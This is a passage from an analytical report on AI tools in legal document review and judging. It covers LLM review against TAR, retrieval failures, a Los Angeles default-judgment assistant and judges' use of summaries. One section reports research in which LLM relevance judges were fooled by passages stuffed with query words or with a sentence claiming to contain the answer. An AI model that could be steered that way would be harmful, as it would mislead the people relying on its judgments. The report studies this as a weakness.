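LLM review replaces labelled examples with written instructions. For large cases, senior lawyers already write a review protocol, from a few to dozens of pages long, that tells junior reviewers what counts as relevant. *Beyond the Bar* describes the first study to use such a protocol as the prompt in a live legal matter, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The LLM compares each document with the instructions and assigns it a category. Some tools also add a written explanation with citations. Documents often end up in a few broad grades rather than a continuous ranking, which limits where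 the lawyers can place the cut-off.

### Recall, precision and the cut-off

Two measures describe how well a review worked:

**Recall** = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

**Precision** = relevant documents found ÷ all documents selected

If a collection holds 1,000 relevant documents and a review selects 1,500, of which 750 are relevant, recall is 75% and precision is 50%. The cut-off is the score below which the party treats documents as irrelevant. Lowering it raises recall because more relevant documents are selected, but it usually lowers precision.

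Very low precision can hurt the receiving party almost as much as low recall. In a US antitrust case over airline fares, one defendant's production had a recall of 97% and a precision of 17%. The defendant handed over 3.5 million documents, of which about 600,000 were relevant, so the other side had to search through nearly three million irrelevant ones.

Recall figures also depend on which stage they cover. Suppose keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, the software ranks 70% of those above the cut-off, and reviewers recognise 70% of the relevant documents they read. Each stage sounds acceptable, but the whole process finds only 34% of the relevant documents (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A party that reported only the software's recall would make the search look about twice as complete as it was.

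Grossman and Cormack reject the view, common among lawyers, that a review passes if it finds 70% of the relevant documents, because relevance is partly a matter of opinion. When two competent teams review the same documents, each accepts at most about 70% of what the other called relevant. A careful review may therefore score 70% when an independent expert judges relevance. A poor review can score 100% if its own reviewers also decide which documents count as relevant.

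### Testing the discarded documents

Counting the relevant documents that a review missed would require reading the whole collection, so lawyers estimate the number by having someone read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share of discarded documents that are relevant is called the elusion rate.

Relevant messages can remain in the discarded pile even when a sample of it contains none. Suppose Norwood's lawyers read 20,000 of their 200,000 messages, discard the other 180,000, and find nothing relevant in a sample of 1,600 discarded messages. With 95% confidence, the true elusion rate is no higher than about 0.23%, but that rate would still mean about 414 missed messages. If the plant manager's message is in the discarded pile, the chance that the sample includes it is below 1%.

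Grossman and Cormack recommend a test that checks the human reviewers as well as the software. It combines 400 documents that the party plans to hand over, 400 that human reviewers read and rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded. An independent reviewer labels the shuffled documents without knowing which group each came from. If keywords narrowed the collection first, the test adds 1,600 documents that the keywords excluded. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), which they wrote with three colleagues, develops this idea into a way to compare TAR with full manual review, using a sample that doesn't predetermine the result.

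### The Redgrave case study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of LLM review with an older technology-assisted review (TAR) process. The LLM review used aiR for Review, from the software company Relativity, and the TAR process used Relativity's active learning tool. Both were run on the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal requirements, so mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

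An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either tool's answers, and judged 73 of them relevant. Against those judgments, the LLM's recall was 87.7% (95% confidence interval 77.9% to 94.2%), compared with 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) for the older process. The LLM's precision was lower, at 28.6% compared with 39.2%. The LLM workflow took about 18 hours of lawyers' time, while the older one took a team of 24 people 1,123 hours, according to *Results Are In*, an account on Relativity's blog by Robert Keeling, one of the study's researchers.

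It is hard to tell from percentages alone how much relevant evidence a review missed. The elusion rates, 1% for the LLM and 3% for the older process, make both results sound nearly perfect. If 7.3% of the whole collection is relevant, as in the sample, it contains about 3,285 relevant documents. The LLM, at 87.7% recall, missed about 404 of them, and the older process, at 64.4%, missed about 1,170.

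The LLM missed about 191 documents if the top of the interval, 94.2%, is correct, and about 726 if the bottom, 77.9%, is correct. Even this range is too narrow, because the total of 3,285 is also an estimate. A sample of 1,000 with 73 relevant documents is consistent with roughly 2,600 to 4,100 relevant documents in the full collection.

None of these figures measures the importance of the missing documents. Recall counts the fortieth copy of a delivery schedule the same as the only message that supports a defence. Norwood's lawyers could find 99% of the relevant documents and still miss the manager's January message, the best evidence for Calder's second defence. A review with 80% recall that found the message would be fairer to Calder. This is a reason to check what kinds of documents a test sample turns up, as well as how many.

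The study also exposed a weakness in the usual test. The team running the older process sampled the documents it had set aside and concluded that it had found 100% of the relevant material. The random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that when a reviewer wrongly marks a document as irrelevant, the mistake both removes the document and trains the software, so the standard check cannot detect it. The study attributes the 64% to this team and set-up, not to active learning in general.

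### Cormack and Grossman's reply

In October 2026, Cormack and Grossman published *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, a reanalysis of the same data, which Redgrave had given them. They argue that the headline figures are not comparable because the two processes did different tasks. In the older process, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a junior contract lawyer then agreed that it was relevant, whereas the LLM's selections counted without that check. When both tools do the same task, most of the LLM's advantage disappears.

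| Who makes the final call | Recall of the LLM tool | Recall of the older tool |
|---|---|---|
| As Redgrave reported it: the LLM in one process, reviewers in the other | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Reviewers in both | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software in both | 88% | 97.2% |

The last row also shows that the older process lost relevant documents mainly during human review. The software had put nearly everything relevant in front of the reviewers, who then rejected about a third of what the expert considered relevant. The LLM's selections lose nearly as many relevant documents when the same reviewers screen them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that hurried human review misses relevant documents than that the older ranking method is weak.

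But the 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the older tool had put 34,409 documents before the reviewers, about three-quarters of the collection, whereas the LLM selected roughly 10,000. A party that hands over most of its files will achieve high recall, and Cormack and Grossman accept that such a production would probably be disproportionate. S-CAL is a better comparison. When they trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, it roughly matched the LLM's recall and precision. Labelling that many documents would take perhaps 50 to 65 hours at the pace of Redgrave's review team. The LLM still needs less human time, but the saving is far smaller than the drop from 1,123 hours to 18 suggests.

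Their second objection concerns the answer key. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the contract lawyers had accepted. To measure such disagreement, Cormack and Grossman divide the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant by the number that at least one does. The expert and the contract lawyers scored 0.32, within the range of 0.16 to 0.35 found in earlier studies of professional reviewers. One expert who judged the same documents twice scored only 0.60 to 0.81 against himself. High recall may therefore partly mean that the person who wrote the prompt understood relevance as the expert did. On this measure the LLM did best of all, at 0.42, when only its two highest grades counted as relevant, and worst, at 0.28, with the wider setting that produced the 87.7% recall.

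The expert also changed ten of his own judgments to relevant after Redgrave showed him the LLM's explanations for 151 documents that he had rejected and the LLM had accepted. Cameron calculates that the expert's first reading had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Nobody tested whether the LLM's explanations would lead him to reject documents he had accepted. No second expert checked the ten changes, so they could be corrections or cases of automation bias.

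The two sides also disagree about why precision was low. Keeling says precision tends to fall when relevant documents are rare. Cormack and Grossman answer that relevant documents were much rarer in a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, at between 0.3% and 1.5% of the collection, yet precision ranged from 67% to 88%.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Keeling's account appeared on the blog of the company that sells the tools, while Cormack and Grossman hold the trademark on CAL and a patent on S-CAL. Their shared data still show fairly clearly that, on this one collection, an LLM with a good prompt did about as well as established methods and worked much faster than a conventional review team. It is unclear how far this extends to other cases, because Redgrave tested only one prompt on one matter. Opioid litigation has also been widely written about, and an LLM may do worse on a dispute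 that has not.

### How LLMs misjudge relevance

Search engine researchers have tested LLM relevance judgments much more widely than lawyers have, though on web passages and encyclopedia articles rather than case files. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine LLMs from 2023 and 2024 with trained human judges. The judges called 33% of the passages relevant. GPT-4 with a short prompt called 53% relevant, and some other models went above 70%. GPT-4 was right 92% of the time when it called a passage irrelevant, but only 56% of the time when it called one relevant.

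Many of the errors occurred because the passage shared words with the search query. To test this, the researchers generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query into them. GPT-4, given the short prompt, rated about 26% of these nonsense passages "perfectly relevant". GPT-4o, a newer model, made this error much less often. The researchers also inserted a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer, which caused errors in fewer of the larger models.

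*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in four small open models that made yes-or-no relevance judgments. The models rated between 19% and 45% of passages as more relevant than human judges had, and only 2% to 11% as less relevant. Their confidence averaged above 95% even when they were wrong, so a lawyer could not use it to decide which documents to check. Shortening a passage while keeping its meaning lowered its rating.

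Overrating mostly gives the parties more to read, since the LLM selects too many documents. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) found that some models also accepted too many documents, but that the larger and more modern ones were too strict, which is more worrying for a party seeking evidence. The models performed especially poorly when only a small passage in a long document was relevant. In litigation, that passage might be one sentence about the factory floor in 60 pages of board minutes.

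These findings suggest which documents to check, but they don't give an error rate for the tools lawyers now use, because the models tested were older or smaller and the documents were different. A weekly status report headed "oven delivery: delay and extension", for example, could rank above the manager's short message, which contains neither "delay" nor "extension". The planted-word experiments also point to a risk for the receiving party. If Calder uses an LLM to search what Norwood hands over, documents that repeat the terms of the claim could push the ones that matter down the ranking, whether or not anyone intended this.

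### Who sets the prompt and the cut-off

The party that holds the documents normally makes both choices and has reason to make them in its own favour. Cormack and Grossman observed in 2015 that a lawyer searching for the opponent's benefit may have little incentive to search as well as possible. They designed their version of CAL to leave the user few choices beyond labelling documents.

A prompt gives the user much more discretion. In experiments by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4 labelled 31%, 53% or 57% of the same passages relevant, depending on which of three prompts it received. Norwood's lawyers could ask an LLM for "messages in which Norwood agreed to a later delivery date". That request would leave out the manager's message, which shows that the delay did no harm but doesn't mention any agreement. A request for "anything on when Norwood needed or could use the ovens" would include it.

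The cut-off allows similar choices. Cormack and Grossman found only two usable settings for aiR, one that included documents graded "marginal" and one that excluded them, and no principled way to choose between them. A party that excludes the marginal documents saves work and hands over less. With S-CAL, lawyers can see the estimated recall at each cut-off and defend their choice by comparing the extra reading with the extra evidence.

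How much of this the other side may inspect is an open question. Redgrave has released its data but kept its prompts confidential, and lawyers in a real case may argue that a prompt reveals their strategy. In older disputes over TAR, parties often fought over which documents should train the software. Grossman and Cormack thought these fights wasted time because there was no evidence that hand-picking examples helped. They advised the parties to concentrate on a valid test of the result.

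That advice works less well for LLM review, because the test can repeat a mistake in the prompt. If Norwood's lawyers define relevance as agreement to a delay, the person who reads the test sample will apply the same definition. The manager's message will count as irrelevant, and measured recall may still be excellent. Calder can catch this only by seeing the definition. A lawyer can read a page of written instructions and object to a missing issue in an hour, while checking thousands of labels would take weeks.

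The law has not settled what a party must do. US courts approved TAR in *Da Silva Moore* (2012) and *Rio Tinto* (2015), but Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) reported that no US authority had declared generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents to hand over. In England and Wales, the Law Gazette reports that a lack of guidance has slowed adoption and that a working group is considering a best-practice guide. Existing duties still apply. Cameron points to Rule 26(g) of the US federal rules and Practice Direction 57AD in England and Wales, and argues that lawyers cannot meet their duty to check their disclosure by relying on a number the tool reports about its own work.

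### When one side has better tools

Unequal software threatens equality of arms when it keeps Calder from seeing or testing evidence. Norwood can rerun its search with a different prompt whenever its case changes. Calder can only search what Norwood has handed over, so better software would not help Calder find a message that Norwood never produced.

Inequality can also arise after the documents change hands. A party that receives 3.5 million documents, of which only 17% are relevant, needs a ranking tool to find the evidence, and a small company may not be able to afford one. An arbitrator could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the producing party to narrow its selection or share its relevance scores. The scores would let Calder start with the documents that Norwood's tool rated highest, though relevant documents that the tool underrated would still rank low.

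Cheaper tools may narrow the gap. The Law Gazette reports that generative AI could reduce costs in ways that favour smaller firms. Some older methods are already cheap. Cormack and Grossman ran S-CAL on ordinary computers in eight seconds, after less than an hour of preparation. They could not compare this with the cost of aiR, because Relativity declined to say how much use a subscription includes or what it charges beyond that. Without such figures, an arbitrator will find it hard to judge a party's claim that a wider search would cost too much.

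### What a fair review protocol records

Parties can avoid many of these disputes by agreeing on a review protocol before anyone runs the search. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use LLMs to screen studies for a review, and *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) gives them a checklist that transfers well. It asks them to report "lost evidence", which is simply 100% minus recall, and to fix an acceptable level in advance, with reasons. It also asks for the prompts, the number of failed outputs, and complete counts of right and wrong decisions in both directions. Adapted to a legal dispute, a protocol would record:

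- whose accounts the party searched, for which dates, and any keywords it used to shrink the collection first;
- the software and model version, and the full definition of relevance, with later changes to the prompt or labelling instructions;
- who wrote the prompt or labelled the documents, and whether a person or the software made the final call;
- the cut-off and the reason for choosing it, fixed before the party knew which damaging documents it would exclude;
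- files that the tool could not read or classify, and what happened to them;
- the test of the result, including how many documents came from each discarded group, who read them without knowing their source, and the counts and confidence intervals;
- what the party must do if the test reveals an important missed document.

The record of human decisions deserves as much attention as the software settings. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues watched experienced barristers review documents for a major Irish case and found several anomalous patterns of behaviour that could have significantly affected the outcome if nobody had controlled them. *Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering* describes one remedy, in which a second person rereads documents that a reviewer rejected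 near the top of the ranking or accepted near the bottom. Many of the documents missing in the Redgrave study would have been among those rejected near the top, because the ranking had surfaced the evidence and the reviewers rejected it.

The protocol for the oven dispute could be short. It would name the plant manager's account, include both of Calder's defences in the definition of relevance, and let Calder comment on the wording before the search. If the test sample contained a message about the unfinished floor, Norwood's lawyers would have to search the discarded documents again for others like it. The arbitrator could enforce these terms without understanding the classifier.

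## Relying on AI to find and summarise the evidence

The person who decides a case may never read some of the documents that the parties have exchanged and filed. The file in the oven dispute runs to 3,000 pages, which would take the arbitrator 100 hours to read once at two minutes a page. The arbitrator may therefore be tempted to ask an AI tool which pages matter. Lawyers using technology-assisted review work through a ranked list and know where they stopped. An arbitrator who asks an AI tool a question gets a finished answer, usually with links to the supporting pages but no indication of which pages it left out.

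### From scanned pages to an answer

Many tools that answer questions about a case file use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which takes five steps:

1. Text recognition software turns images of pages into text.
2. The software splits the text into passages, often one per page.
3. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the user's question.
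4. The software compares the question with every passage and keeps a fixed number of the closest ones, such as the top ten.
5. An LLM receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer from them.

Evidence can disappear at any of these steps. Text recognition can fail on faint scans and handwriting. Rodriguez (2025), a federal judge in Texas, writes in *Judging AI* that many documents in the US federal courts' filing system have never been through text recognition, so a search cannot find them. Splitting can separate a lawyer's question at the bottom of one transcript page from the witness's answer at the top of the next.

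The comparison in step 4 typically uses cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The score is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. It measures resemblance, so a passage can score highly without helping to answer the question.

*Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) lists four biases that earlier researchers found in this kind of search. Short passages score higher than long ones containing the same evidence. Passages also score higher when they repeat the question's wording rather than paraphrase it, have the evidence near the start rather than the end, or mention a key name repeatedly. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) suggests that the bias toward short passages comes from compressing a whole passage into one vector. Many models average over all the words,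 so unrelated text dilutes the evidence. The plant manager's twelve-word message about the ovens makes up 3% of a 400-word page of chat messages.

Keeping more pages reduces the risk but does not remove it. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for vectors of any fixed length, some collections contain combinations of documents that no question can return together as the top results. The proof covers models that use a single vector per document, and it cannot be used to predict which combinations will fail. This limit matters because a decision-maker weighing a disputed fact needs both sides' evidence at the same time.

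### When the decisive page ranks eleventh

Suppose Norwood handed over the manager's January message that the floor would not be ready until April, and Calder filed it as an exhibit. It sits halfway down a page of chat about staff rotas and flour orders. The arbitrator asks, "Did the late delivery of the ovens cause Norwood any loss?", and the tool keeps ten pages. With invented scores, the ranking might look like this:

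| Rank | Page | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Norwood's claim, under the heading "Loss caused by late delivery" | 0.74–0.72 |
| 3–6 | Statement of Norwood's finance director on lost sales | 0.70–0.65 |
| 7 | Calder's defence, denying that the delay caused any loss | 0.64 |
| 8–9 | Norwood's letters complaining about the late delivery | 0.62–0.61 |
| 10 | The late-delivery clause in the contract | 0.59 |
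| 11 | Chat page with the manager's message | 0.58 |

The LLM then writes that the late delivery caused loss to Norwood, and that Calder denies this but has no document to support the denial. Every page it cites exists and the links all work. But the claim that Calder has no supporting document is true only of the ten pages the LLM received. Calder filed its best exhibit properly and on time, and the arbitrator has not considered it, so Calder has lost part of its right to be heard.

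If the arbitrator had asked when Norwood could have started using the ovens, the message would probably have ranked in the top ten. But an arbitrator would only think to ask that if they already suspected that the factory floor mattered.

Checking whether the sources support an AI's answer does not reliably reveal that its search missed the right documents. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tested LLMs on questions about Canadian case law, with another LLM grading the answers. Google's Gemini answered 58% of the questions correctly when it received the right documents, and 43% when it had to rely on search results. But the documents it had supported almost the same share of its statements in both cases, 78% and 77%.

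In *Legal-DC* (2026), one search returned passages containing the word "responsibility" but missed the clause that answered the question. When a search fails like this, the LLM may still write a fluent answer from the irrelevant passages. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes a general shift in legal AI from inventing sources to citing real ones incompletely.

AI tools can still make mistakes when they have only a few documents to search. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defence lawyers asked 100 questions of NotebookLM, a RAG tool that had a small set of relevant briefs to work from. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including wrong references to the source documents.

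### The Los Angeles default judgment study

Despite these weaknesses, a RAG tool can help people review a file more accurately. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested one on debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, but it must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Only 6% of defendants in the Los Angeles court's debt collection cases respond, so this check is the only protection for most of them. The court handles up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year, and its attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements.

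The researchers first measured how well the court was doing without AI by auditing 188 cases in which companies that buy unpaid debts had won default judgments. Three trained law students labelled each case independently, taking about 14 minutes each, and the researchers used the majority view. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have barred judgment, such as a claim filed after the four-year time limit or missing proof that the company owned the debt. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct first. The researchers estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand wrong judgments of this kind a year.

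They then built the Default Assistant with the court's judges and attorneys. It collects quotations before writing an answer, whereas many RAG tools write the answer and its citations together or add the citations afterwards. For each requirement, it retrieves four or ten pages, and an LLM (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) copies out the quotations and tables needed to judge that requirement. Ordinary matching software looks for each of these in the original file, substitutes the exact original text and discards anything it cannot find. The LLM receives only the remaining quotations when it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes its explanation. The reviewer can open the original page with the quoted words highlighted.

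This procedure stops the LLM from relying on an invented quotation, but it cannot recover a page that the search missed. The researchers say such misses were rare in the 20 cases they used for development. But files across the whole sample averaged only about 55 pages, so ten pages is nearly a fifth of a typical file, compared with 0.3% of the file in the oven dispute.

In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant's recommendations, and both groups used the same checklist of seven requirements. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time, or about 13 seconds less per requirement. The gains were largest where reviewers had to search several pages for a fact. Accuracy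 on the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt was 95% with the assistant and 86% without it, and accuracy on the last payment date and the time limit was 88% with it and 78% without.

The sample contained few defective cases, so the trial says less about catching bad claims than about overall accuracy. Each group completed 204 reviews, and the published percentages translate into these counts:

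| Type of defect | Reviews with the defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim should fail | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Amount should be lower | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Company should correct the papers | 44 | 38 | 39 |

For the most serious defects, the assistant benefited defendants only by helping students catch one more. It had a larger effect on valid claims: students without AI wrongly found a serious defect in about 35 of the 193 reviews that had none, and students with AI did so in about 17. This improvement mostly helped the debt buyers, who are also entitled to an accurate decision. The clearest gain for defendants was in spotting inflated amounts.

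Some students followed the assistant's wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. This over-reliance appeared across the requirements but affected few cases, and the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. But the study lasted only a few hours, and people may check less carefully after months of mostly correct recommendations.

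The results also show that comparing AI with an ideal human reader would be misleading. The court rejected none of 92 sampled requests for default judgment, although the audit found major defects in six. The unaided students caught 8 of 11. They were new to the work, but they had a checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's staff. A court could presumably get some of this improvement without AI by giving its staff a checklist and more time. The trial could not measure how much, because every participant had both.

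The findings are much harder to extend to contested evidence. In a default case only one side has filed anything, so there is no opposing exhibit for the search to miss. The lawyers also knew all seven requirements in advance, and the developers adjusted the search wording for each one. Checking whether a sworn declaration exists or whether two amounts match seldom requires deciding which of two witnesses to believe. The researchers tested for one kind of bias by changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, which barely changed the assistant's accuracy. They did not test other possible sources of bias, such as addresses.

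Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that the team and the court are moving to trials in real court settings. The trials should show whether court staff, who have more experience and less time than the students, benefit as much.

### Pointing to the text or replacing it

The Default Assistant gives reviewers a recommendation and shows them the original words. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested these two kinds of help separately and together in an earlier experiment, *Building a Better Lawyer*. They asked 206 law students to read three legal complaints and answer questions about the facts, the allegations and the strength of each case. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw the complaint with AI highlighting, some saw both and some saw neither. The highlighting was darker on words that had more influence on the model's summary.

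Students with highlighting alone finished about 30% faster than those without AI, averaging just under 16 minutes compared with just over 22. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group, with no significant differences.

It is unclear why the highlighting worked. Students who had it did no better on questions where it covered the answer. In a related analysis, they split their reading time across the parts of each complaint in the same proportions as other students, so the highlighting did not seem to draw them away from the rest of the text. That is reassuring for anyone worried about missed evidence, since the whole document stays on the screen and the reader can ignore the colours.

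The experiment tested single-sentence summaries, so it does not show that summaries in general are useless. A sentence such as "Defendant wrongfully attempted to collect a debt" could hardly answer detailed questions about a complaint, and an LLM can now write a much fuller summary than this tool did in 2022. The researchers also used only complaints for which two lawyers had rated the AI summary fit to publish (58 out of 100), so they did not test what happens when the AI emphasises the wrong things. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, under an agreement that guaranteed academic freedom.

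A British government pilot tested longer summaries in real cases, though with civil servants rather than judges. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Officials given the summaries spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts, and a sample check found no difference in the quality of their decisions. But specialists had already checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot does not show whether officials would have caught the faulty summaries themselves.

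The summaries contained no references to the transcript, and some officials said the summaries saved them little time as a result. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris said that officials must still read all the evidence in a claim. If they do, the summary serves as an orientation or a reminder, as several officials described it. Using it becomes riskier if growing caseloads lead officials to read the summary instead of the evidence.

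### Judges' experience with exhibits and testimony

Rodriguez tested a tool called Merlin on the record of a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. It helped his staff find documents and testimony quickly, which had been difficult with the court's keyword search. He also asked it to summarise how Texas voters can vote from their cars at the kerb, and asked an intern to do the same from one witness's testimony. Merlin answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses, but Rodriguez found its summary more general and less focused than the intern's.

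The two published summaries also differ in that only the intern's includes testimony that the process may take upwards of 45 minutes. Merlin's gives no duration and does not cite that part of the transcript, which is understandable because the judge had asked how the process worked, not how well. A judge deciding whether election rules burden voters would still want to know how long it takes, and nothing in Merlin's fluent, well-cited summary suggests that anything is missing.

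After publishing his decision on the free-speech claims, Rodriguez asked Merlin to draft an opinion on one of them. An LLM wrote 1,685 summaries covering all the uploaded material, then produced 12 pages from those summaries. This design avoids a top-ten cut-off, but the draft can only use details included in the first round of summaries. Only two or three pages were relevant, and some discussed parties the court had already dismissed. The draft also used the legal test that the plaintiffs had proposed. Rodriguez had chosen the same test, but he suspected that the tool used it simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs, which would mean that a party could gain an advantage by repeating itself.

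His second prompt was much more detailed and produced what he called impressive results, including specific events that campaign groups had cancelled because of the new law. But he asked for examples of "difficulties and confusion" and for conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the groups' speech. He did not ask for evidence that groups had understood the law or carried on as before. This did no harm because he had already decided the case, but in an undecided case the same prompt could produce one-sided findings from a balanced record.

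Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, quotes Rodriguez on a similar use. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. This one-sided search makes some sense for a motion to end the case before trial, because the judge has to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. When the judge is also deciding who wins, searching for innocent explanations matters just as much.

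AI summaries are easier to justify when the judge can check them in full. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a UK tax case in the First-tier Tribunal, Judge Christopher McNall used AI to summarise documents before ruling on a disclosure request. The parties' arguments were all in five written submissions and their enclosures. He heard no witnesses, and nobody's honesty was at issue. He treated the summaries as first drafts and satisfied himself that they were accurate.

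Courts are also trying AI on larger files. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), about six civil judges in Los Angeles are testing Learned Hand, a tool that condenses hundreds of pages of motions and drafts rulings. Its founder says it checks every sentence of a draft order against its sources and links to them. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported in May that the company tests the tool for accuracy and bias but had not published results. The sentence checks cover only what is in the draft, so even if they work perfectly, they won't show that an exhibit was left out.

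Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge in Colorado, considers the loss of the intermediate choices behind a ruling more dangerous than hallucinations. *Invisible Judgments* describes a ruling as the product of many "micro-judgments", such as which filing to read first, how to frame the issue and which facts deserve the most attention. A judge who relies on a law clerk's memo already doesn't see many of these. An AI tool makes them in seconds and delivers only a polished answer, so the judge has even less opportunity to question them.

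In the oven dispute, a tool might build its chronology around whether Norwood agreed to a later date rather than when Norwood could have used the ovens. An arbitrator who saw only the finished chronology might not realise that it could have been built around the other question.

Dominguez Braswell proposes tools that pause at such points. Before offering any analysis, for example, the tool would ask the judge to frame the issue and then show that wording next to each party's. The article admits that these checkpoints could reinforce a first instinct or give false reassurance, and that developers would need to test them. (Whether decision-makers should form a view before they see AI advice is a question for the later section on reviewing its output.)

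### Checks that can recover missing evidence

An AI tool's answers should at least link to the source pages, so that the arbitrator can catch an invented quotation or a wrong description in seconds. Links work best when they open the exact passage, as in the Los Angeles tool. If the answer gives only a document name, the arbitrator may have to search a 60-page exhibit. But links only help the arbitrator check the pages that the answer uses.

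The arbitrator needs to search separately for contrary evidence. In the oven case, one search would look for evidence that the delay caused loss, and another for evidence that Norwood could not have used the ovens before April. The second search should use wording from Calder's defence, because similarity scores depend heavily on the words of the question. Asking the LLM whether it has missed anything may not be enough, since some tools will answer from the same ten pages they have already retrieved. The arbitrator can also search for an exact word such as "floor" and read the pages just below the cut-off. Reading the pages ranked 11 to 30 would take about 40 minutes at two minutes a page, and they would include the manager's message.

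The parties can help too, because they know which documents support them. An arbitrator could ask each side to list its ten most important exhibits on each disputed issue, and read all of them however the software ranks them. This and a contrary search would take little time compared with reading 3,000 pages, but none of the experiments described above tested either, so nobody knows how much evidence they would recover.

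The arbitrator should read in full any exhibit that could decide the case, along with the messages or testimony around it. Suppose a manager's message in January suggests that a late delivery of ovens would do no harm, but a week later the manager writes, "Builders are ahead, floor done by end of Feb, need those ovens on time after all." The January message would still be genuine, and an AI tool could quote it perfectly, but it would no longer show that the delay was harmless.

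## Asking AI how the law applies

An arbitrator who has found the evidence still has to decide how the law applies to it. In the oven dispute, the contract requires a signed document for any change, and the arbitrator could ask an LLM whether the plant manager's informal agreement counts. Judges already ask such questions. According to Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal in England used OpenAI's GPT to summarise the law and called it "jolly useful".

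A legal database returns cases to read. An LLM usually returns a conclusion with arguments for it, much like a memo from a junior colleague, and it is tempting to treat this as a neutral second opinion. A neutral answer would depend only on the facts and the law. It would not change because the other party's arguments came first, because the user worded the question differently or because one side had a better lawyer. Researchers have now tested LLMs on all of these points. (A later section covers the parties' right to answer an AI's legal view.)

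### The choice-of-law experiment

The best results for AI come from *Silicon Formalism*, a study by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago. They gave GPT-5 a task that 61 US federal judges had done in an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann, which was to decide which state's law applied in a fictional lawsuit over a car accident. Some participants sat as judges in Wyoming, where a strict rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a flexible standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

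In Posner and Saran's study, GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, according to Computertrends' Czech report *AI jako soudce*. Posner and Saran found no hallucinations or logical errors in GPT-5's answers. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the more sympathetic party.

The 52% does not mean that federal judges get the law wrong half the time. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some of the "errors" may be judges who read it differently from the experimenters. In two of the four Wyoming versions, every judge followed the law. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French report, also describes a design flaw that Klerman and Spamann acknowledge. The strict rule always pointed to the state of the accident, and the flexible standard to the parties' home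 state. A judge who preferred the accident state's law would therefore have seemed better at following rules than standards. Each version also had fewer than eight judges on average, and GPT-5's training data may have included the original experiment.

Not all LLMs did this well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%, no better than choosing between the two states at random.

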